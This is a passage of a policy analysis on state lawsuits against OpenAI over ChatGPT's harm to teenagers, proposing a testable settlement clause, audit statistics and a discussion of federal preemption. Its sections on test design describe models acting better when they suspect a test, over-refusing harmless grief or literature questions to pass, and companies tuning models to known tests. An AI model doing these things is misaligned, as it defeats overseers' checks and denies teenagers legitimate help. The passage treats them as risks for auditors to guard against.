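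OpenAI said it shared the attorneys general's concerns and was training ChatGPT to recognise distress and calm conversations down, according to *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* (Friedman, 2025). OpenAI did not accept any particular demand in its statement. Microsoft declined to comment. Six of the signatories, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia, have since sued OpenAI.

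OpenAI and others have adopted some of these safeguards voluntarily, but the company or a later buyer can withdraw them. Character Technologies, which restricted minors' use of its chatbots, is now in bankruptcy. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general told the court that these restrictions are incomplete and voluntary, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A settlement should therefore also bind any later owner of the chatbot.

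### Meta's limits on mistaking children for adults

The age-checking part of the Meta judgment comes closest to setting a numerical standard for an AI model. Meta must use software to estimate whether a user is an adult, and the judgment limits how often that software may mistake a minor for an adult. For tools that Meta buys, the limit is 3% for users aged 13 to 15 and 10% for those aged 16 and 17. Meta's own tools have looser limits in the first year.

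Up to 300 of 10,000 users aged 13 to 15 could therefore pass as adults, and up to 1,000 of 10,000 aged 16 and 17 could too. The gap makes sense because a 17-year-old is much harder to tell from an 18-year-old than a 13-year-old is, and mistaking a 17-year-old for an adult probably does less harm.

The judgment also controls how Meta measures these rates. Meta may not test a tool on its training data, because software can do well on that data and badly on new examples. The tests must check for differences between demographic groups. Federal scientists found in 2024 that the accuracy of age estimation varied with a person's age, sex and country of birth, as eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* notes. An outside body must certify the results, and the tests must be repeated every year.

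Before the settlement, Meta had published no error rates for its age checks. A commentator quoted in PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* called this part of the settlement "reasonably good" because it includes measurement.

New Mexico's court order against Meta requires the company to verify a user's age only if its own software flags the account as possibly belonging to a child under 13, and Meta sets the threshold for flagging. The AVP Association, a trade body for the age-checking industry, points out that the court set no accuracy standard or minimum detection rate and required no independent audit. The association's members would profit from stricter rules, but it is right that without these requirements Meta could comply while missing most of the children.

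It is easier to test whether a model judged a user's age correctly than whether it handled a conversation well, because age can be checked against a birth certificate and there is no document to check for whether a reply to a suicidal 15-year-old was good.

### Rite Aid and a rule without a number

The FTC took a different approach to a faulty AI system in December 2023, when it settled with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting. The system produced thousands of false matches. Staff acted on them by following customers, searching them, and in some cases accusing them in front of their families or calling the police.

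The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, or even asked its suppliers whether they had. It also alleged that the company did not track false matches afterwards, and that these were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas.

Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. According to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, if the company later wants to use a similar system, it must first set up a programme to monitor for physical, financial and reputational harm, and for harm that falls more heavily on people of a particular race, sex or age, or with a disability. It must stop using a system if it cannot control the risks, and its chief executive must certify compliance every year.

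The Rite Aid order sets no maximum error rate. If Rite Aid brought back facial recognition and one match in 20 was false, the company could say the risk was under control, and the FTC would have to persuade a judge otherwise. With Meta's 3% limit, both sides know in advance how many errors are too many.

The duty to stop would still be worth copying, because Meta's error limits are of little use unless exceeding them has a consequence. Rite Aid's five-year ban would be a poor model for chatbots. The company could sell medicine without facial recognition, but banning minors from ChatGPT would also take away the homework help that most of them use it for.

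### A clause for teenagers in crisis

A settlement could combine Meta's error limits with Rite Aid's duty to stop. The clause below applies both to a chatbot's replies to minors who are thinking of suicide or self-harm. Its terms and amounts are invented.

| Part of the clause | Term |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | If a user says they intend to kill or injure themselves, and the company knows or has good reason to believe they are under 18, the chatbot must not encourage them, supply a method or advise them to keep it secret. It must suggest a crisis line or a trusted adult. |
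| Test set | 1,000 conversations, each based on a different situation. An independent auditor writes them with clinicians, and the company may not see them or train on them. |
| Grader | Two clinicians judge each conversation without knowing which version of the model produced it. A third decides if they disagree. |
| Limit | The true failure rate must be below 3%, with 95% confidence. Supplying a method even once fails the test. |
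| Result | Up to 20 failures is a pass. From 21 to 39 leads to a second test of 5,000 conversations. Forty or more is a fail. |
| Retest | Every three months, and before any change to the model, its standing instructions or its safety filters reaches minors. |
| Remedy | Within 48 hours of a fail, the company restores the last version that passed. If it has none, a fixed message with a crisis line replaces the model's replies in these conversations. It pays $1 million a week to crisis services until it passes. |

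If two clinicians each grade 1,000 conversations and spend ten minutes on each one, they need about 333 hours in total. At $100 an hour, that costs roughly $33,000, or $1.7 million a year if the company updates its model every week. OpenAI could easily afford this, but it might ruin a small company with a tutoring program, so a settlement with a small company would need fewer tests or shared ones.

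A settlement could also realistically require a company to restore an earlier version of its model. OpenAI took about a day to do this after its sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. Requiring a fixed message is a cruder remedy, because a teenager who gets the same three sentences every time may give up and close the app.

The 3% limit mainly governs milder failures, such as failing to mention a crisis line. If 10,000 teenagers had such a conversation in a week, it would allow nearly 300 bad replies. That may be far too generous where a child's life is at stake, which is why there is also a ban on supplying a method. If a model supplies none in 1,000 tests, the rule of three (divide three by the number of tests) supports a true rate below 0.3%.

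The limit is also stricter than it looks when the test conversations are hard. In October 2025 OpenAI said its retrained model met its standards in 91% of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. On a test that hard, the model would have had about 90 failures, far more than the limit allows, while on a set of easy questions it might have had none. The parties should therefore test the current model before they agree on a limit, and could lower the limit each year as models improve. At a limit of 1%, for example, 1,000 tests would allow only four failures.

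### Why 20 failures and not 30

To support the claim that a model's true failure rate is below 3%, a company needs fewer than 30 failures in a sample of 1,000, because a model that fails 4% of the time will sometimes have only 30 by chance. The number must be low enough that a model with a true rate of 3% would rarely have so few failures.

Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 3%. The number of failures in 1,000 independent tests then follows a binomial distribution, as the number of heads in repeated coin tosses does, with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of about 5.4. The chance of 20 or fewer failures is 3.3%, and the chance of 21 or fewer is 5.2%. A 95% confidence level allows a chance of at most 5%, so the cutoff is 20 failures.

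If the state had to prove that the company was over the limit, it would need at least 40 failures, because a model with a failure rate of exactly 3% has a 6.2% chance of 39 or more failures and a 4.4% chance of 40 or more. Between 21 and 39, neither side can prove its case at 95% confidence, so whoever has the burden of proof loses. A settlement that only sets a limit of 3% leaves open who has that burden, and the parties would end up arguing about it in front of a judge.

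The company has a good reason to want a larger test.

| Conversations tested | Most failures that support "below 3%" | Chance that a model with a true rate of 2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 13% |
| 300 | 3 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 56% |
| 5,000 | About 129 | Over 99% |

A model with a true failure rate of 2% complies with the limit, but it would fail a 1,000-conversation test almost as often as it passed. Even a model with a true rate of 1.5% would have about a 29% chance of failing at least one of four quarterly tests. This is why the clause requires a larger test, instead of a penalty, after a middling result.

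Checking each group of teenagers separately takes many more conversations. If the auditor split the 1,000 conversations evenly among five groups, each would get 200, which would support a 3% limit only if at most one failed. A model with a true failure rate of 1% in every group would meet that standard in all five only about 1% of the time. The auditor should either test 1,000 conversations for each group or look only for large gaps between groups.

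The figures also assume that the tests are independent. A company could easily undermine this by writing 50 scenarios and running each 20 times. If the results of two runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 tests provide only as much information as about 95 independent ones. Supporting a 3% limit takes at least 99, even with no failures. The clause therefore requires 1,000 different situations.

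The auditor must also count every attempt. A model with a true rate of 3% has a 3.3% chance of passing one test. If the company could run the test 20 times and submit the best result, its chance of passing would be nearly 50%.

### What the judge can enforce

A judge can hold a company in contempt only if the order made clear what it had to do. In 2018 an appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD because it told the company to run a reasonable data security programme without specifying what would be reasonable. An order requiring ChatGPT to "respond safely to minors" would have the same defect.

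The clause deals with this by naming four things the chatbot must do or avoid. The parties should also attach a grading guide with dozens of sample replies, including borderline ones. Suppose a girl says she wants to die and asks the chatbot not to tell her mother. A reply that agrees to keep quiet but urges her to call a crisis line satisfies one part of the clause and arguably breaks another. Clinicians should settle such cases before the test rather than leave them to lawyers afterwards.

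A 3% limit leaves little room for graders' mistakes. If clinicians wrongly failed 2% of good replies, a perfect model would average 20 failures and often miss the cutoff. OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about which replies were good. Graders would probably agree more on narrow questions, such as whether a reply named a method, than on whether it was appropriate. The auditor should measure the graders' agreement in a trial run and rewrite any question they often disagree on.

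### When the model changes

AI companies change their chatbots constantly, and even a small change can matter. OpenAI's first fix for GPT-4o's flattery changed only the model's standing instructions. The sample clause therefore covers changes to instructions and filters as well as new models.

This creates a problem in an emergency. If OpenAI discovers that a certain phrase gets ChatGPT to supply suicide methods, it should not have to wait for 333 hours of grading before fixing the fault. The clause should let the company make an urgent safety fix at once and test it within, say, two weeks. To prevent abuse of this exception, the company would have to tell the auditor the same day what it changed and why.

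Retesting would also give OpenAI's safety committee definite results to act on. The 2025 restructuring terms allow the committee to stop a release but never require it to. A settlement could require the committee to stop a release after a failed test.

### Long conversations

Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT went on for months. Most tests use far shorter conversations because long ones take more work to write and grade. But a model can respond well to a single frightening message and still respond less well gradually over 200 messages.

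Mixing short and long conversations in one test can hide a high failure rate in the long ones. If a model fails 1% of 900 short conversations and 10% of 100 long ones, it has only 19 failures in 1,000 conversations and passes the test.

The clause should therefore set a separate limit for long conversations, with its own 1,000 tests. In some tests, the user should mention suicide only near the end, after weeks of talk about school and friends that the chatbot remembers. Nobody can write thousands of such conversations by hand, so the auditor would have another AI model play the teenager. It is uncertain how closely the model would resemble a real teenager, so clinicians would need to check a sample of the conversations.

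### When the company knows the test

If OpenAI knew the 1,000 conversations, it could train ChatGPT to answer them well without making it any better with real teenagers. The Meta judgment addresses a version of this problem by keeping training data out of the tests. The auditor can do the same for chatbots by publishing the rules but not the conversations, and by replacing some conversations each time.

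An auditor can reuse conversations from earlier tests to check whether the company has tuned the model to the test, deliberately or not. If the model fails 1% of the reused conversations and 6% of new ones, the company probably has. The auditor should count only the new conversations towards the result.

Keeping the test secret would prevent a company that fails from seeing what went wrong. After each test, the auditor could release the failed conversations and stop using them in later tests. The company could then fix the faults, and outside researchers could judge whether the test was fair.

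### When the model suspects a test

A model may behave better if a conversation looks like a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among the main reasons testing only the finished model is not enough. Apollo, a company that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has also worked with OpenAI on research showing that models' awareness of tests and oversight affects their behaviour.

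A chatbot may respond differently when a conversation looks like a test, a problem that does not arise with age-checking software and did not arise with Rite Aid's cameras. The settlement's terms can reduce this problem but cannot remove it. The auditor can base the test on real conversations, keep the spelling mistakes and changes of subject, and send the messages through ordinary accounts. It can also check the model's written reasoning for signs that it treated the conversation as a possible test, though a model may not write down everything that affects its reply.

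The best way to check the test is to compare its results with the chatbot's replies to real teenagers. The auditor could read a random sample of their crisis conversations on the company's servers, with names removed, and apply the same grading guide. If the model failed 1% of the tests and 5% of the real conversations, the company should not be able to rely on the tests.

Those conversations are hard to find, however. The company would use software to pick them out, and the software may miss the same conversations in which the chatbot failed to detect the danger. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, so an auditor picking users at random would have to check about 670 to find one. A different detector, built by the auditor, would catch some of the conversations that the company's software misses.

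### Refusing too much

The easiest way for ChatGPT to pass the crisis test would be to stop discussing anything sad with teenagers. It could give only a crisis line number in response to an essay question about *Romeo and Juliet* or a message from a boy whose grandfather has died. It would then never encourage suicide, but it also wouldn't help many of the teenagers who needed it.

The clause therefore needs a second test of 1,000 harmless conversations on grief, medicine, literature and low mood, with a limit on wrongful refusals. If the limit were 5%, the model could wrongly refuse at most 38 of them to show with 95% confidence that it met the limit. The same version of the model would have to pass both tests, since otherwise the company could submit a cautious version to one and a helpful version to the other.

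The right limit is a matter of judgement, and before choosing one, the state would be wise to measure how often the current model refuses.

### Duties to test and limits on results

Some lawyers would leave out the 3% limit and require only a good testing process. Rite Aid's order and the Pieces terms both work this way. The Pieces terms make the company explain its accuracy figures but don't require a particular level of accuracy. A process duty is easy to enforce because the company either ran the test or did not. It also stays useful longer than a number as technology changes, and doesn't punish a company for choosing a difficult test.

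A company can follow a process and still sell a dangerous product. The opioid distributors had monitoring systems while they were raising pharmacies' limits almost automatically. If a settlement required OpenAI only to test ChatGPT and write a report, the company could find a 15% failure rate, record it and release the model anyway.

A limit on results prevents that, but it makes a lot depend on one imperfect test. The safest arrangement is to use contempt for breaches of process and fixed remedies for bad results. A company that skipped a test, hid a result or released a version that had failed would be disobeying a court. A company that tested honestly and had 45 failures would restore the old version and pay the agreed sum. It would still have a financial reason to hide a bad result, but it would not need to hide one to avoid contempt.

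### Auditors and embedded evaluators

The whole clause depends on an auditor who can test a model and is willing to fail it. AI companies recently began letting outsiders do similar work. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

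Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. The programme, announced on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

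NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it falls short of the pledge, but welcomes it because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to let them in.

The programme is weaker than a settlement because OpenAI agreed to these visits and can decline to renew them. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed most manipulation, it could tell the public but could not make OpenAI improve the tests. A court-appointed auditor stays for the period set in the order, and the state can go back to the judge if the company ignores the auditor's findings.

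The evaluators nevertheless have some advantages over the auditor in the Meta judgment. They can see a model during training, when a fault may be easier to correct. Apollo argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The evaluators also publish their own reports, whereas the public gets only summaries from Meta's auditor. However, OpenAI can redact confidential information from the evaluators' reports and ask for delays.

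Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. A settlement should give the auditor the same right. Then, if OpenAI let the auditor test ChatGPT only in short conversations, the auditor could tell parents that a pass didn't cover long ones.

States could hire from the same groups, but these groups mostly study whether models deceive or escape control. Few of their staff are likely to have treated a suicidal teenager, so the auditor's team would also need clinicians. Some of the groups also work with the companies they would judge, as Apollo has in joint research with OpenAI. OpenAI's programme has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, but a settlement should go further by letting the states choose the auditor and having the company pay the fees through the court.

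## Different rules in different states, and federal preemption

Eleven states have sued OpenAI in eleven courts, and each could win a separate order. Critics consider this the greatest flaw of state enforcement. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo to staff, quotes President Trump's complaint that state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and is especially hard on start-ups.

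Supporters of federal preemption argue that states will demand different things of the same chatbot, and that a company cannot cheaply make a model behave one way in Ohio and another in Oregon. They conclude that the company must either disobey some states or obey the strictest one everywhere, and that either result is worse than a single national rule.

### How different the demands are

The states mostly agree about what is wrong. The eight complaints of October 14 share long passages, and 42 attorneys general signed the list of demands in December 2025. Most UDAP statutes also use wording from the same federal act.

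The states disagree more about remedies. Texas and Florida want to keep minors off ChatGPT, while other states want it to be safer for them. California wants OpenAI to change how it tests models. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* cites a Reuters report that the October plaintiffs also want courts to bar OpenAI from building self-improving models without first making sure the models are aligned with human values.

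These are opening requests, and judges or negotiators will probably narrow them. But banning minors and offering them a safer version require different products, so the states could well end up with different rules.

### One model in many states

A company can vary much of a chatbot's behaviour by state. OpenAI already gives teenagers a different version of ChatGPT, and its first fix for GPT-4o's flattery changed only the model's standing instructions. OpenAI could add an instruction for users in Kansas, or switch off memory for them, using their billing or internet addresses to guess where they are. It would sometimes guess wrong, because people travel and can disguise their location. After Illinois restricted AI therapy in August 2025, some therapy apps blocked users in the state.

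But each version needs testing. One round of the crisis test in the sample settlement clause would cost about $33,000. If every state required a different version of ChatGPT, testing all 50 would cost about $1.7 million a round. OpenAI could pay that, but a small company with a tutoring program would probably stop operating in some states.

A company can't divide its training and laboratory work by state. OpenAI trains a model once, for everybody. If a judge in Faulkner County, Arkansas, barred it from developing self-improving models, the order would in practice apply to the whole country. The fragmentation argument is therefore much stronger against orders about developing models than against orders about what a chatbot says to a state's residents.

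### Duties that differ, accumulate or conflict

Many differences between state laws are harmless. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. A company that reports every incident to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines. New York has in effect set the deadline for California too. That matters little for reporting, but it would matter more if one state's judge decided which subjects a chatbot may discuss.

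State duties that are each reasonable can be unreasonable in combination. Suppose each state runs its own crisis test on a fresh sample of conversations, and a good model has a 95% chance of passing each test. Its chance of passing all of them is about 60% with ten states and 8% with fifty.

| States with their own test | Chance that the model passes every test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
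| 10 | 60% |
| 50 | 8% |

If a company had to pass all 50 states' tests before releasing a model nationally, it would fail 12 times out of 13, even though no state had set an unreasonable standard. States can avoid this by accepting one auditor and one shared test.

State rules truly conflict when obeying one state means disobeying another. Tests for hacking ability could create such a conflict. California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own published safety framework, so if OpenAI's framework promised a hacking test before every release, OpenAI would have to run it. In August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to stop tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion until it could run them safely. If an Iowa judge went further and banned hacking tests completely, OpenAI could not release a new model without defying either California or Iowa.

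OpenAI could still avoid the conflict by rewriting the framework, asking the Iowa judge to allow tests in a properly isolated environment, or releasing nothing. True conflicts like this seem rare, and careful drafting would prevent most of them.

### When one state's safeguard is another state's bias

States are more likely to clash over filtering, because they disagree about what a neutral answer is. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested the companies might be breaking Missouri's consumer-protection law by presenting biased answers as neutral.

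This was a weak use of the law. A ranking of presidents is an opinion, and a judge could not order a chatbot to move Trump up the list without violating the First Amendment. Missouri would have needed to show that a company made a false statement about its product, such as advertising a chatbot as politically neutral after secretly training it to favour one party. Even so, a company that receives such a letter may decide it is safer for its chatbot to stop discussing presidents.

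Other attorneys general want companies to adjust what their models produce. In a comment to the FTC that 20 other attorneys general joined, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) argued that no model is neutral to begin with, because developers shape it through their choice of data and training. The office gave the example of a hiring tool that rejects older applicants. It treated correcting such a tool as part of making a lawful product.

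Suppose Massachusetts required a company to correct a tool of this kind, and Missouri called the correction a deceptive distortion. The company could probably satisfy both states by telling employers about the correction. If Missouri instead demanded uncorrected scores, the company could supply a different version there. The main difficulty would be for an employer comparing applicants from both states for the same job, because it could not rank them fairly using two versions.

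### The parties and the coalitions

Seven of the eight states that sued in October have Republican attorneys general, as do Florida and Texas. But in the investigation reported in June, New York's Letitia James, a Democrat, served the subpoena on June 12 for a coalition of 42, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* names New York and California as the coalition's leaders.

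Neither party holds 42 attorney general offices, so the coalition must include both parties. The split seems mainly about timing and tactics, since the Republican states sued while the larger group was still collecting documents. The parties also wanted broadly similar things on the Hugging Face incident. Republicans wrote to OpenAI in August to demand safer testing, and California's Democratic attorney general sued over the incident in November.

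The two political parties disagree much more about bias. Of the eleven states suing OpenAI, only Arizona and California joined the Massachusetts comment. An order about suicide instructions is therefore more likely to win support from both parties than one about discrimination or political slant.

Large bipartisan groups of attorneys general are common in consumer protection. Law360's *2025’s Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* counts 42 who asked Meta to block more advertisements for investment scams, and 50 who asked the Justice Department to act against illegal offshore gambling. But it is easier for attorneys general to sign a letter than to agree on the terms of a settlement.

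Earlier coalitions agreed on common terms largely because the defendants wanted them to. The tobacco companies, opioid distributors and Meta all wanted to end as many suits as possible at once. The distributors paid more when more local governments joined, and Meta promised settling states that it would match any better terms it later gave another state. The attorneys general did not need to share a political outlook for these incentives to work.

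States suing the same company have taken years to reach common terms, and not all of them have done so. The tobacco cases took four and a half years and the Meta suits nearly three. Florida and Texas made their own deals with the tobacco companies, and neither is among the 51 jurisdictions in Meta's main settlement. Both states are now suing OpenAI. If OpenAI settles, the most likely result is that a large group of states will have the same terms and a few will have their own. If it fights every case and loses several, nothing will require the judges' orders to match.

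### Rivals that have not settled

Even if every state accepted the same terms, those terms would bind only the company that signed. Levy notes that Meta's safety measures did not apply to the whole industry, and that Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. Some payments under Meta's settlement depend on whether those competitors do so.

A rough calculation shows when this gap matters. Suppose teenagers in crisis have 10,000 conversations with chatbots in a month, half of them with ChatGPT, and 4% of conversations on every service include a dangerous reply. That makes 400 dangerous conversations. A settlement that cuts ChatGPT's rate to 1% reduces the total to 250. If a fifth of ChatGPT's conversations then move to its rivals, the total rises to 280, still well below 400.

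The result is worse if the rivals are more dangerous. If 10% of their replies were dangerous, the total would start at 700 and fall to 550 after the settlement, but it would return to 700 if a third of ChatGPT's conversations moved to them. States can therefore settle with OpenAI without waiting for an industry-wide deal, but they should pursue the most dangerous rivals soon afterwards.

### Pork and the commerce clause

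OpenAI could also argue that the Constitution already forbids a patchwork of state rules. It gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and judges have inferred from this that states may not unduly obstruct that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this rule the dormant commerce clause.

The Supreme Court made such arguments much harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs raised in very tight confinement, wherever the farm was. Californians get nearly all their pork from other states, so most of the cost of converting farms fell outside California. The producers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere, but they did not claim that this law favoured Californian farmers.

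All nine justices rejected that as a general rule. The Court also rejected, by five votes to four, the producers' claim that the law's burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighed its local benefits. But most justices kept that balancing test, so OpenAI could still make a similar claim with stronger evidence.

An order about ChatGPT's replies to teenagers in Kansas would resemble California's pork law. It would cover only what OpenAI supplies in Kansas and would not favour Kansas companies. OpenAI could keep a separate version of ChatGPT for Kansas, as a farmer could keep separate pigs for California.

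Arkansas would have more trouble defending an order about what OpenAI may develop in San Francisco. The pork ruling left room to challenge laws that directly regulate dealings with no connection to the state. The state could reply that OpenAI sells ChatGPT to people in Arkansas, but that is a weak connection to a model nobody there can use yet. California has a much better claim to regulate OpenAI's testing, because the company is based there.

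### What the executive branch has done

Federal law can preempt, or override, state law only if Congress passes it or an agency issues it using power that Congress gave the agency. Trump's executive order of December 2025 therefore does not preempt state AI laws by itself. According to *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), the order told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws, especially any that make models alter truthful outputs or require disclosures that might violate the First Amendment. It also created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states.

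| Federal step | State laws written for AI | General UDAP statutes |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Does not displace them by itself | Does not displace them |
| Litigation task force, January 2026 | Stay in force unless a court blocks them | Outside its stated purpose |
| FTC's proposed statement, July 2026 | The FTC argues that some conflict with federal law | Mostly unaffected |
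| House draft, June 2026 | Would suspend those about developing models for three years | Would probably survive, with doubt about laboratory cases |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Would override them | Depends on the final wording |

JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that the task force changes no company's duties until a court rules. On April 24, the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences between groups while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Colorado replaced the law three weeks later. The equal-protection argument would not help OpenAI against a claim that it lied to parents.

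The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was due on March 11, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, but appeared only on July 1 and is still a proposal. The agency reasons that users expect a chatbot to try to answer accurately, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers answers towards an ideological goal. By this reasoning, federal law would displace a state law that required such steering.

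This theory is close to Missouri's, and it would give the FTC considerable power over AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* calls it "fairly aggressive" for part of a campaign to reduce AI regulation. The theory is of limited use against state law, because the FTC accepts that a company can avoid deception by telling users what its model is designed to do, and a company could do that while obeying the state law. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the notice would have to be prominent and lasting, not buried in the terms of service.

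The International Center for Law & Economics told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible for a company to obey both state and federal law. The FTC could still argue that a state law is an obstacle to the purpose of federal law, even when a company can comply with both. That argument is harder to make under the FTC Act, because the Act has coexisted with state consumer laws for decades and, as the FTC concedes, does not expressly displace them.

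Most of the orders that states want against OpenAI would not require secret steering. Making ChatGPT less sycophantic should make its answers more accurate. Refusing to give a suicidal teenager a suicide method withholds true information, but OpenAI could announce that policy on the sign-up page. The proposal may matter more in states whose judges follow the FTC's current views in interpreting their own UDAP statutes. Florida's judges would not have to give it special weight, because it came after July 2017.

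### Congress after the elections

Congress could displace state law far more easily than the White House could, and many members want to. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a House draft that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

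Under that wording, SB 53 would probably be preempted, while a UDAP statute that covers used cars as well as chatbots would probably survive. California's suit over OpenAI's testing is harder to classify because it uses a general law to challenge how a company develops models. OpenAI would argue that the suit does what Congress meant to prevent, and California would answer that the draft covers laws, not lawsuits. Congress could settle this with a sentence stating whether general consumer laws still apply to testing.

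*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a later Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Under this draft, states would at least get a serious federal regime in return for giving up their laws. They should still insist on keeping their consumer suits, because a federal office that screens models before release may not notice a misleading advertisement in one state.

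In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, Barmann (2026) reported in mid-November that a comprehensive bill had still not passed, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections and were preparing to take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state rules to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

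Trump can veto any bill that Congress passes, so a new law will probably need support from both parties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a broad ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. Republican attorneys general are suing OpenAI, which gives Republicans who dislike AI regulation a reason to leave UDAP statutes alone. The executive order told Trump's advisers not to propose preempting state child safety laws.

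### The case for letting states differ

A national rule is better than a patchwork of state rules only if it exists and is reasonably good. The attorneys general who signed the Massachusetts comment argue that states have acted because Congress has not, and that they are "laboratories of democracy" whose successful policies others can copy. The record supports the first claim. States sued the tobacco companies 15 years before Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes, and they obtained limits on teenagers' use of Instagram while Congress was still debating the subject.

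The best evidence for letting states experiment comes from laws that require companies to tell people when their data has been stolen. California passed the first in 2002, and every state had one by 2018. Because the states acted in different years, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti could compare states with and without a law. In 2011 they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6%. They could not have made that comparison if Congress had imposed one rule on every state at once.

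States learn much less from many of their policies because nobody measures the results. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), Colorado replaced its AI law with a lighter one, based mainly on disclosure, weeks before the original was due to take effect. It is useful that a state can revise a law this quickly, but Colorado never found out whether the original would have worked.

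Settlements could provide better evidence if states planned for it. Suppose half the states in a settlement with OpenAI required break reminders after 30 minutes and the other half after an hour. An auditor could compare how long teenagers stayed on ChatGPT in each group and how often they returned late at night. After a year, all the states could adopt the better rule, so the differences between them would be temporary. This experiment would be easy to run, but nobody should use the same method to test rules on whether a chatbot supplies suicide methods.

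Experiments are also safest when a mistake mostly affects the state that made it. If Idaho chooses a poor rule on break reminders, it mostly harms Idaho's teenagers, and Idaho's voters can complain to the official who chose it. But if Idaho relaxed the rules for testing a model that can hack, the mistake could harm a hospital in Maine. This is a good reason for Congress to take over the rules on testing dangerous models first, and to let states keep enforcing their consumer laws against what chatbots say to their residents.
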